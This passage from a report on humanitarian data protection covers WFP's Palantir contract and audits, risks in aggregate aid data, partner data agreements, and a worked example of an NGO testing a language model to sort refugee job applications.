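Campaigners dispute how complete the separation is. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter to WFP, cites Tech for Bad's finding that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the main applications around SCOPE, for "data reconciliation". The finding raises a fair question but does not contradict Bauer, because DOTS could reconcile data without receiving anyone's name. For example, if SCOPE shows that people collected 10,000 rations and a warehouse shows that 10,400 left, DOTS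 could find the gap from the two totals. WFP could settle much of the dispute by publishing a list of the fields DOTS takes from SCOPE.

### The leaked audit and the new contract

In August 2025 WFP's internal auditors rated privacy and risk-management problems in its partnership with Palantir "high priority", according to the Global Digital Justice Forum, which quotes the leaked audit. The auditors found that WFP had not adequately addressed privacy concerns about DOTS raised inside and outside the agency, and that it had no "clearly defined exit strategy". These findings carry more weight than the campaigners' general objections to Palantir because they come from WFP's own auditors, who could see documents that outsiders can't, but they are not evidence that Palantir misused anything.

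A 2020 legal audit reportedly flagged contract wording that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". This could mean making WFP's own system run faster or improving products that Palantir sells to armies. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell which.

WFP has reportedly renewed its partnership with Palantir for another five years, but sources disagree about when. The Global Digital Justice Forum gives July 2026. However, *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described WFP as still preparing to renew on 10 August. Tech for Bad's petition, created the next day, said WFP would sign that month. August therefore seems more likely, unless WFP approved the deal in July and signed it later. *Drop Palantir* (2026), published in October by the digital rights network APC, says only that WFP has "reportedly renewed"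 the partnership. The price and other terms do not appear to be public.

The campaigners want WFP to withdraw from the contract, commission an independent public review and set dates for moving to another system. They argue that a company so close to the US military shouldn't run the main data system of an agency that depends on being seen as impartial. Access Now has also warned that aid organisations could lose their protection under international law by working with military-linked companies. Losing that protection would be an extreme result of using logistics software, but an armed group that distrusted the supplier could attack a convoy even if the law still protected it.

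WFP's strongest reply is that DOTS helps it feed people, and that people could die if it were removed during several famines. This is a good argument against an abrupt exit, but a weaker one for signing up for five more years without an exit plan, particularly after the auditors had pointed out that WFP lacked one. The campaigners link the Palantir contract to the Gaza breach as another sign of poor data protection, but WFP says the breach had no connection with Palantir's software, and no public evidence contradicts this.

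### How totals can expose a group

Removing names protects individuals much better than it protects communities. Suppose WFP gives each person 15 kilograms of food a month and sends 30 tonnes to a village one month. Anyone who sees the delivery record can work out that about 2,000 people there receive food. If the next month's delivery is 45 tonnes, roughly 1,000 more people have probably arrived. An armed group that had just driven a minority from a nearby town could guess where they had gone.

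The records can also show which roads the trucks use and where they meet obstacles. A force that wanted to starve an area could use this to decide which bridge to block. In *Palantir and the UN’s World Food Programme are partnering*, Privacy International argued more generally that humanitarian data create risks for whole populations as well as for individuals. At a very small site, a total may describe a single household, which could then be re-identified.

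Much of this information also exists outside DOTS. Drivers know the roads, governments clear convoys, and satellites can photograph a growing camp. But DOTS makes the information easier to use by putting the dates and quantities of thousands of deliveries in one place. The Global Digital Justice Forum accepts that there is no proof that anyone has used WFP's data to restrict access to food. WFP says DOTS contains no personal information, but that doesn't resolve the concern, because none of these examples depends on knowing anyone's name.

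### Why leaving a supplier is hard

Exporting the data is usually the easiest part of changing suppliers. WFP could probably copy its delivery records out of Foundry in a common format, but the rules that connect those records, the screens staff use and the calculations behind those screens might work only on Palantir's platform. In that case, another supplier would have to rebuild and test them. WFP would then need to run both systems for a time, since an error in the new one could send food to the wrong place.

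An agency can also find it hard to change suppliers because its staff have learned one system. The Global Digital Justice Forum says Palantir's customers come to depend on the company's engineers. If WFP's technicians can't explain how part of DOTS works, they can't write a specification for its replacement.

Donated software makes it harder to switch suppliers. WFP's 2019 agreement with Palantir was "pro bono", with a reported value of about $45 million, or $9 million a year. According to UN procurement data, WFP contracted only $2.5 million in related support from Palantir between 2017 and 2024. A rival that charged full price would look expensive even if its product were cheaper to build, and WFP would have to find the money while donors were cutting its budget.

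The British government department that ran the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme planned to change suppliers when its Palantir contract ended in 2023, because it expected better value. After looking into the change, it kept Palantir, according to UKAuthority's *DLUHC retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme*. That scheme operated in one country with a national government's resources, whereas WFP would have to switch in many countries at once or run two systems for years.

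In June 2026 France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the country's domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French company (Euronews, *French security service to replace Palantir with domestic firm*, 2026). The replacement is ChapsVision. Palantir denied the same day that its agreement was ending (Intelligence Online, *Palantir contre Lecornu*, 2026). A government can therefore choose a new supplier and still depend on the old one, because the existing contract may have years left and moving the data may take years.

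WFP has fewer alternatives than France, which has its own software industry and can pay for a domestic product. Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, argue that aid agencies rely too heavily on a few private companies, and on just one for low-orbit satellite internet. They note that WFP's partnership with Palantir survived years of criticism from privacy activists and donors. Several agencies could share the cost of building a replacement, but a single breach or failure of the shared system could then affect all of them.

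## What a humanitarian organisation can do

An organisation has the most influence over an AI tool before it signs the contract. Later, its staff depend on the tool, and leaving the supplier may take years. Most of the useful safeguards therefore come early, and the simplest is not to adopt a tool the organisation doesn't need.

| Step | Who is responsible | Document | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
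| Decide whether the tool is needed | Programme manager | One page on the problem and simpler options | Staff choose the tool first and then look for a use |
| Cut the data | Programme manager, data protection officer | List of fields, with a reason for each | The whole file goes in because exporting it is easier |
| Assess the risks | Data protection officer, with field staff and refugees | DPIA and AI impact assessment | Nobody carries out the recommendations |
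| Agree terms | Director, legal adviser | Contracts with the supplier and partners | Nobody checks whether the partner complies |
| Limit access | IT administrator | List of roles and what each can open | Former staff keep their accounts |
| Inform people | Field staff | Short notice and a spoken version | The notice is vague, or in the wrong language |
| Keep a route to a person | Complaints officer outside the programme | Complaints log with deadlines | The phone line fails and has no backup |
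| Monitor | Someone who doesn't run the tool | Monthly record of errors and complaints | Staff measure only the time saved |
| Stop or leave | Director | Exit plan, proof of deletion | No error rate or date triggers a stop |

In a small charity one person may do several of these jobs, but whoever wants the tool shouldn't also approve the risk assessment.

The decision to adopt a system is easy to rush in an emergency, and each new country or use needs its own decision. WFP suspended food aid in Ethiopia in June 2023 after allegations that people were diverting it. It then expanded SCOPE, its recipient database, to track food from warehouses to households. WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) describes how the agency designed this function around Ethiopia's needs because people there were waiting for food. WFP then introduced it in ten other countries without a steering committee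 to settle what those countries needed. By the end of June 2025, it had completed the rollout only in Ethiopia. The function isn't described as AI, but a language model bought for one emergency could spread to other countries in the same way.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) examines how an organisation's use of people's data could affect them. An AI impact assessment also covers whether the tool works, who it works badly for and whether staff can overrule it. A transcription tool with excellent security could pass the first and fail the second because it transcribes Sorani Kurdish badly. An organisation can include both assessments in one document.

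Many risk assessments score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them, which can be misleading. A remote chance that a militia finds a witness scores 1 × 5, and a near-certain misspelling of a street name scores 5 × 1, so both get a 5. An organisation should list the gravest harms separately and explain why it accepts any that remain.

### What partners have to sign

UN agencies do much of their work through NGOs, whose freedom to use AI depends on the agency's terms. UNHCR's *Data Protection Agreement* and WFP's *Field Level Agreements Data Protection Conditions Frequently Asked Questions* set out what partners must do:

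| Event | UNHCR's terms | WFP's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | Report it within 48 hours, even if only suspected | Report it within 24 hours of discovery |
| A government demands data | Warn UNHCR in writing first, then disclose only what the law requires | Tell WFP within 24 hours and refuse unless WFP agrees in writing |
| A refugee asks to see or correct data | A processor waits for instructions; a controller answers | Tell WFP within five business days and wait |
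| A processor wants to use another company | Give four weeks' notice; UNHCR may object | Get WFP's permission |
| The work ends | A processor deletes or returns the data within 60 days, unless the law requires longer | Delete or return the data and confirm it in writing |

WFP treats its partners as processors, while UNHCR decides project by project. According to UNHCR's *FAQ on Data Protection and Information Security (DPIS) Framework* (2025), partners are usually controllers for case management and processors for distributions and surveys. A processor that pastes UNHCR's records into an unapproved chatbot would normally break its agreement with UNHCR, even if the chatbot deleted them at once, because the company running the chatbot is another processor.

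WFP's rule on government demands protects recipients better in principle than UNHCR's, but it can leave a local clerk to choose between the contract and a police order. UNHCR's wording is more realistic. Neither clause will stop an officer who threatens to arrest someone, so a partner should keep as little data as possible in offices the police can reach.

WFP also bars partners from telling recipients, regulators or the media about a breach without its agreement. Under the GDPR, the controller normally informs the people affected, so an NGO acting as a processor may be able to comply with both the GDPR and WFP's rule. But those people then depend on WFP to tell them, and it took 17 days to tell families in Gaza about a breach. A partner could ask for a deadline after which it may warn people itself.

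One of UNHCR's clauses addresses what happened to the Rohingya lists by barring partners from giving data that UNHCR controls to a refugee's country of origin. The only exception is a three-way agreement on voluntary return that has UNHCR's support and the refugees' consent. Government bodies must sign the same agreement as other partners if UNHCR funds them and they process personal data. A ministry that receives refugee data but no UNHCR funding may come under other terms.

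UNHCR checks partners before sharing data. Partners assess themselves when they apply, and those selected complete a fuller assessment and agree on improvements. In a declared emergency, UNHCR can postpone the fuller assessment, and it isn't needed if the project ends before the emergency does. These exceptions get help to people faster, but a partner that hasn't completed the fuller assessment may handle data during a chaotic mass arrival.

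The NGO needs its own terms with the AI supplier. These should bar the supplier from training on the data, set deletion dates, and require the supplier to give notice before the model changes and to help the NGO move to another system.

### A jobs programme in Jordan

Suppose an NGO based in the Netherlands runs a jobs programme for Syrians in Jordan, with 3,000 applicants for 400 places. A manager proposes having a language model read every household file and work-permit record and pick the best candidates. The figures are invented.

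"Best candidates" is too vague a purpose to test. After discussion, the NGO narrows it to suggesting the occupational group that fits each applicant's experience, so that staff can match people to vacancies. Most of the data is unnecessary for this purpose.

| Data | First proposal | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Job history in the applicant's own words | Model reads it | Model reads it under a code number |
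| Permit group and expiry date | Model reads them | A fixed spreadsheet rule checks them |
| Name and phone number | Model reads them | Only staff see them |
| Relatives, health, income | Model reads them | Not used |
| Interview notes and reasons for fleeing | Model reads them | Not used |

A spreadsheet can compare an expiry date with a start date more reliably than a language model can. The model helps only with free text, such as "eight years in my uncle's bakery, then deliveries".

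The NGO asks each applicant to consent to the AI step. If someone refuses, a staff member sorts their application in the same way and by the same date, and they have the same chance of a place. Consent can be the legal basis for the AI step because refusing doesn't disadvantage the applicant. The NGO still needs a legal basis under both Dutch and Jordanian rules for handling the application itself.

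Before deciding, the NGO asks two staff members to sort 200 histories without seeing the model's suggestions and to settle any disagreements. The model gets 14 wrong, or 7%, which suggests about 210 errors among 3,000 applicants. If staff catch 80% of these, 42 will remain. The NGO then texts all applicants their group and asks them to reply if it is wrong. If half of the 42 people in the wrong group reply, 21 will stay there.

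| Risk | Likelihood and severity at first | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the wrong group misses a job | Likely, moderate | Staff check every suggestion; applicants can correct it | Possible, moderate |
| A renewed permit looks expired | Likely, serious | Nobody loses a place over an expiry date until staff have phoned them | Unlikely, moderate |
| A leak reveals why a family fled | Possible, very severe | The model never receives household files | Very unlikely, very severe |
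| A job history exposes informal work | Possible, severe | The form asks for skills and tells people not to name employers | Unlikely, severe |
| The model misjudges women's unpaid work | Likely, serious | The NGO tests women's histories separately and adds examples such as sewing at home | Possible, moderate |

The fourth risk is that a job history can reveal work someone did before their permit began. This is easy to overlook because a job history seems harmless. A few applicants will name employers despite the instruction.

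Sorting by hand would take four minutes per person, or 200 hours in total. Checking the model's suggestions takes one minute per person, or 50 hours. The assessment, contract and testing take another 60 hours, so the NGO saves 90 hours in the first round and up to 150 in later ones. A reviewer can check two lines about a bakery in one minute, but a household file would take far longer.

The director approves one round, on conditions. Every month a staff member sorts 100 new histories without seeing the model's answers, and the NGO stops using the model if the model gets 13 or more wrong. If the true error rate is still 7%, the model will get that many wrong by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate has doubled, one check will detect it about two times in three, so the NGO also looks at several months' results together. The NGO also stops using the tool at once if there is a breach or an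 untested change of model.

### When the right answer is no

Now suppose a donor wants the model to rank all 3,000 families by need and by their chance of keeping a job. The model would have to read the full household files, so the NGO couldn't remove the most dangerous data. The NGO also has no reliable way to test the ranking, because records of who kept jobs in the past would partly reflect whom employers preferred, perhaps men without young children.

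Human review wouldn't solve this. Spending 20 minutes on each file would take 1,000 hours, and reviewers would have no agreed standard for ranking families. Staff couldn't give a rejected family a clear reason. Because the remaining risk would be high, the GDPR would require the NGO to consult the Dutch regulator before going ahead.

The NGO should refuse. It can publish simple eligibility rules, reserve some places for groups such as single parents, and allocate the rest by lottery. A lottery doesn't account for smaller differences in need, but it takes an afternoon and anyone can understand it.

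Even the safer tool isn't worth having for a small programme. With 300 applicants it would save 15 hours a round, so the programme would need four rounds to recover the 60 hours of preparation.

### Telling people, and answering when they complain

A useful notice is short enough to read aloud. For the jobs programme, it might say: "A computer program will suggest a type of work from what you write. A member of staff will check it. You can ask for a person to do this instead, and it won't affect your chances." It should then give the supplier's name, the deletion date and a phone number. Staff can test the notice by asking five applicants to explain it in their own words.

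Someone other than the person who made the decision should handle complaints and have the power to change the result. The organisation should continue aid while it reviews a complaint, where it can, and correct every copy of a wrong record.

An audit of WFP's work in Chad shows how a complaints system can fail. WFP helped 3.2 million people there in 2025, including 1.3 million refugees. WFP (2026) reported that the complaints hotline didn't work any of the three times auditors called it in February 2026. The call centre had received about 37% of complaints in 2025. Staff had set up two other mobile numbers, but the auditors couldn't establish how well these worked. Only three of the five call-centre employees were present, and there was no plan for covering absences. Some fraud allegations also went to the wrong people.

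The office had recorded 2,851 cases in 2025, fewer than one for every thousand people it helped. When the phone doesn't work, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that most people were satisfied. The auditors also found that WFP hadn't consistently told UNHCR about births, deaths and absences that it learned of at distributions. A family could therefore report a new baby to WFP and still have the wrong household size in UNHCR's records.

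An organisation can find the first of these faults with a phone call. Someone from another office should ring the complaints number every month, in each language it is meant to serve, and follow a test complaint to the end.

### What the main frameworks require

Several frameworks cover AI or data in humanitarian work. They share most principles but differ in how much an organisation must do to follow them.

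| Framework | What it adds | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| UNHCR's AI Approach, 2025 | AI impact assessment at the planning stage, bias checks, human oversight, design with refugees | None |
| ICRC's AI policy, 2024 | Starts from a humanitarian need and applies precaution and "do no harm" | None by a state regulator; the ICRC has its own independent data protection commission |
| Inter-agency guidance on data responsibility, revised 2023 | Registers of data, impact assessments, sharing protocols and incident records, for all data and not only AI | None |
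| UN principles on AI, 2022 | Necessity, fairness, privacy, explanation and human oversight | None |
| Core Humanitarian Standard, an NGO code revised in 2024 | Complaints routes and careful handling of personal information; not specific to AI | Voluntary certification by outside auditors |

The inter-agency guidance is the most practical starting point for an NGO because following it produces documents that staff can use every week. The UN principles are better as a checklist when someone proposes a tool. Whichever it uses, the NGO must still follow the laws that apply to it.

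UNHCR has the most elaborate internal structure. A Transformation Governance Board oversees digital projects, a high-level working group sets direction on AI, and a group of senior managers and technical experts advises. An Architecture Review Board checks whether a tool is secure, works with other systems and can grow. The security chief keeps a register of applications, and offices must record risks. UNHCR doesn't specify which of these bodies can reject a tool because it endangers refugees. With so many groups involved, each could assume that another had checked for that danger. UNHCR also doesn't promise to publish the impact assessments.

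UNHCR does not appear to have replaced its AI Approach in 2026. WFP's rules are changing more. It adopted an AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 and described it as the first of its kind in the UN (WFP, 2025). In March 2026 it was seeking a consultant to draft a privacy policy for its governing board, including rules on oversight bodies (WFP, *Consultant, Privacy & Data Protection Board Policy*). WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) judged the agency's AI governance broadly in line with that of other UN bodies, but its formal structures less developed than the private sector's.

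### How well organisations follow their own rules

The most detailed evidence comes from an internal audit that WFP published in August 2023. The audit covered nine country offices and 16 partner organisations, mostly for the period January 2021 to March 2022.

| What auditors looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessments by country offices | 4 of 9 had done them |
| Procedures for people's data rights | 2 of 16 partners had defined these rights |
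| Evidence of having informed people about the use of their data | No partner kept any |
| Records of how the partner used data | One partner kept them |
| Encryption of personal data | Missing in 66% of cases |
| Staff with data protection or security roles | Missing at 80% of partners |
| Data protection in checks on partners | In none of the reports examined |

All 16 of the WFP partners examined had weaknesses, though international NGOs did better than local ones. Sixteen of 977 partners are too few to give a precise failure rate. Country offices often decided whether to do an assessment based on whether they had money and trained staff, and not always on the danger to recipients. Nobody followed up the recommendations. When partners lost laptops, they recorded the missing equipment without considering whose data was on it.

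An earlier internal audit had already found sloppy handling of sensitive data at WFP, according to a report by the news agency IRIN that Dissent (2018) relayed on the website DataBreaches.Net. WFP told IRIN that it would address the weaknesses and spend more on its systems. WFP has made progress since, setting up a Global Privacy Office in 2021 and writing stricter partner contracts.

Yet a review of nine country office audits in the 2026 report of WFP's inspector general found that some offices had built data protection into their procedures while others had nothing in place. WFP also removed its regional data protection leads during its 2025 restructuring. A separate audit found that WFP still needed to carry out privacy risk assessments for SCOPE and finish its guidance on which uses of data count as high-risk. Without that guidance, an office can't easily tell when it must do an assessment.

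There is less evidence on UNHCR. *Audit of the use of the Profile Global Registration System*, by the UN's internal auditors (OIOS), made eight important recommendations about UNHCR's case database. The public listing marks none as implemented, though it may be out of date. UNHCR has become faster at acting on audits in general. OIOS's *Internal audit in the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2025) reports that 31% of open recommendations were overdue in June 2025, down from 77% two years earlier.

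The UN migration agency, IOM (2021), rated its own protection of migrants' data "partially effective" after an audit with 12 findings, nine of them high priority. It said it had not received the extra money it needed to fix them. IOM's external auditor has also found that most of its offices were only at the basic level of cybersecurity.

Less is known about whether staff follow rules on AI. In the 2025 survey of humanitarian workers, AI use was far more common than formal AI policies, so many staff had no formal policy to follow.

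### Organisations that police themselves

Critics point out that the same organisation often chooses the tool, assesses its risks, keeps the assessment private and rules on complaints. This objection is strongest against UN agencies, because an NGO in Amsterdam or Nairobi also answers to a regulator.

Auditors do examine the UN agencies and publish embarrassing results, as WFP's did, but they usually arrive after the harm and can't order anyone to act. They are also losing funding. WFP's inspector general's office cut its 2025 budget by 8.6% and dropped five planned assignments. It now expects to audit high-risk entities every 3.1 years and low-risk ones every 13.7 years. It postponed another assignment at managers' request, and WFP's executive director approves changes to the audit plan. According to UNHCR (2025), OIOS cancelled three planned audits of high-risk areas at UNHCR, and the agency's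 oversight committee heard that auditors were reviewing how much assurance they could still give.

If an agency published its assessments of AI tools, more people could check the tools. It could leave out security details and still release the data fields, the error rates for different groups, the remaining risks and the name of whoever approved the tool. Redaction can prevent such checks, as it did with the asylum tools of Britain's Home Office, so the agency should decide in advance which parts it will always publish.

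Donors have more power than auditors because they can withhold money. They could refuse to pay for a tool until they have seen a test on real users and an exit plan. WFP's auditors reportedly found that its Palantir partnership had no exit plan. But donors have also encouraged agencies to collect biometrics and share data, so their interests aren't the same as refugees'. Requiring only "an assessment" would also mostly produce paperwork.

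UNHCR promises to design AI with refugees. Their involvement matters most before an organisation buys a system, when they can still influence the decision. In the Jordanian example, a Syrian worker would probably have spotted the danger of naming employers sooner than a data specialist in Amsterdam. An NGO should pay refugees for this work and hear women and minorities separately. A refugee panel can't consent on behalf of other refugees, and it has little influence if managers can ignore its advice without giving reasons.

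If an agency made only one of these changes, publishing the results would be the best choice, because auditors, donors and refugees could all use them. Refugees would still have no independent body that could order a correction.

### What a small NGO can afford

A charity that has lost a third of its income can't hire a privacy lawyer or run its own language model. UNHCR's guidance for partners even has an entry for those whose staff use Gmail because the organisation has no email domain of its own. But several of the commonest failures in WFP's audit are cheap to fix. A small NGO could take these steps first:

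1. Tell staff which AI tools they may use, and that refugee files never go into a personal account. This takes one page and a meeting.
2. Turn on encryption and two-step login. Most recent phones and laptops can do this at no extra cost.
3. Stop collecting details that nobody uses, and delete old copies.
4. List what data the NGO holds, where they are and who can open them. A spreadsheet is enough.
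5. Give refugees the name and number of someone who can correct a mistake, with a deputy for absences.
6. Write a short assessment before introducing any tool that reads personal records.

The first three steps reduce the harm from a leak even if the NGO never buys an AI system, so they should come before a longer policy. The sixth step takes more skill, but NGOs can share the work. If twelve NGOs split the $60,000 annual cost of a data protection officer, each pays $5,000. They can also reuse one another's assessments of the same software, as long as each checks its own data and users. In WFP's audit, the few partners that had done privacy assessments had not shared the results with WFP, so both sides risked paying for the same work.

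UN agencies should pay part of the cost of meeting the requirements they write. WFP's auditors named underinvestment by partners as one cause of the failures, and a contract that demands encryption, training and a report within 24 hours should include money for them. Without that money, a small NGO is safer sorting its applications by hand.
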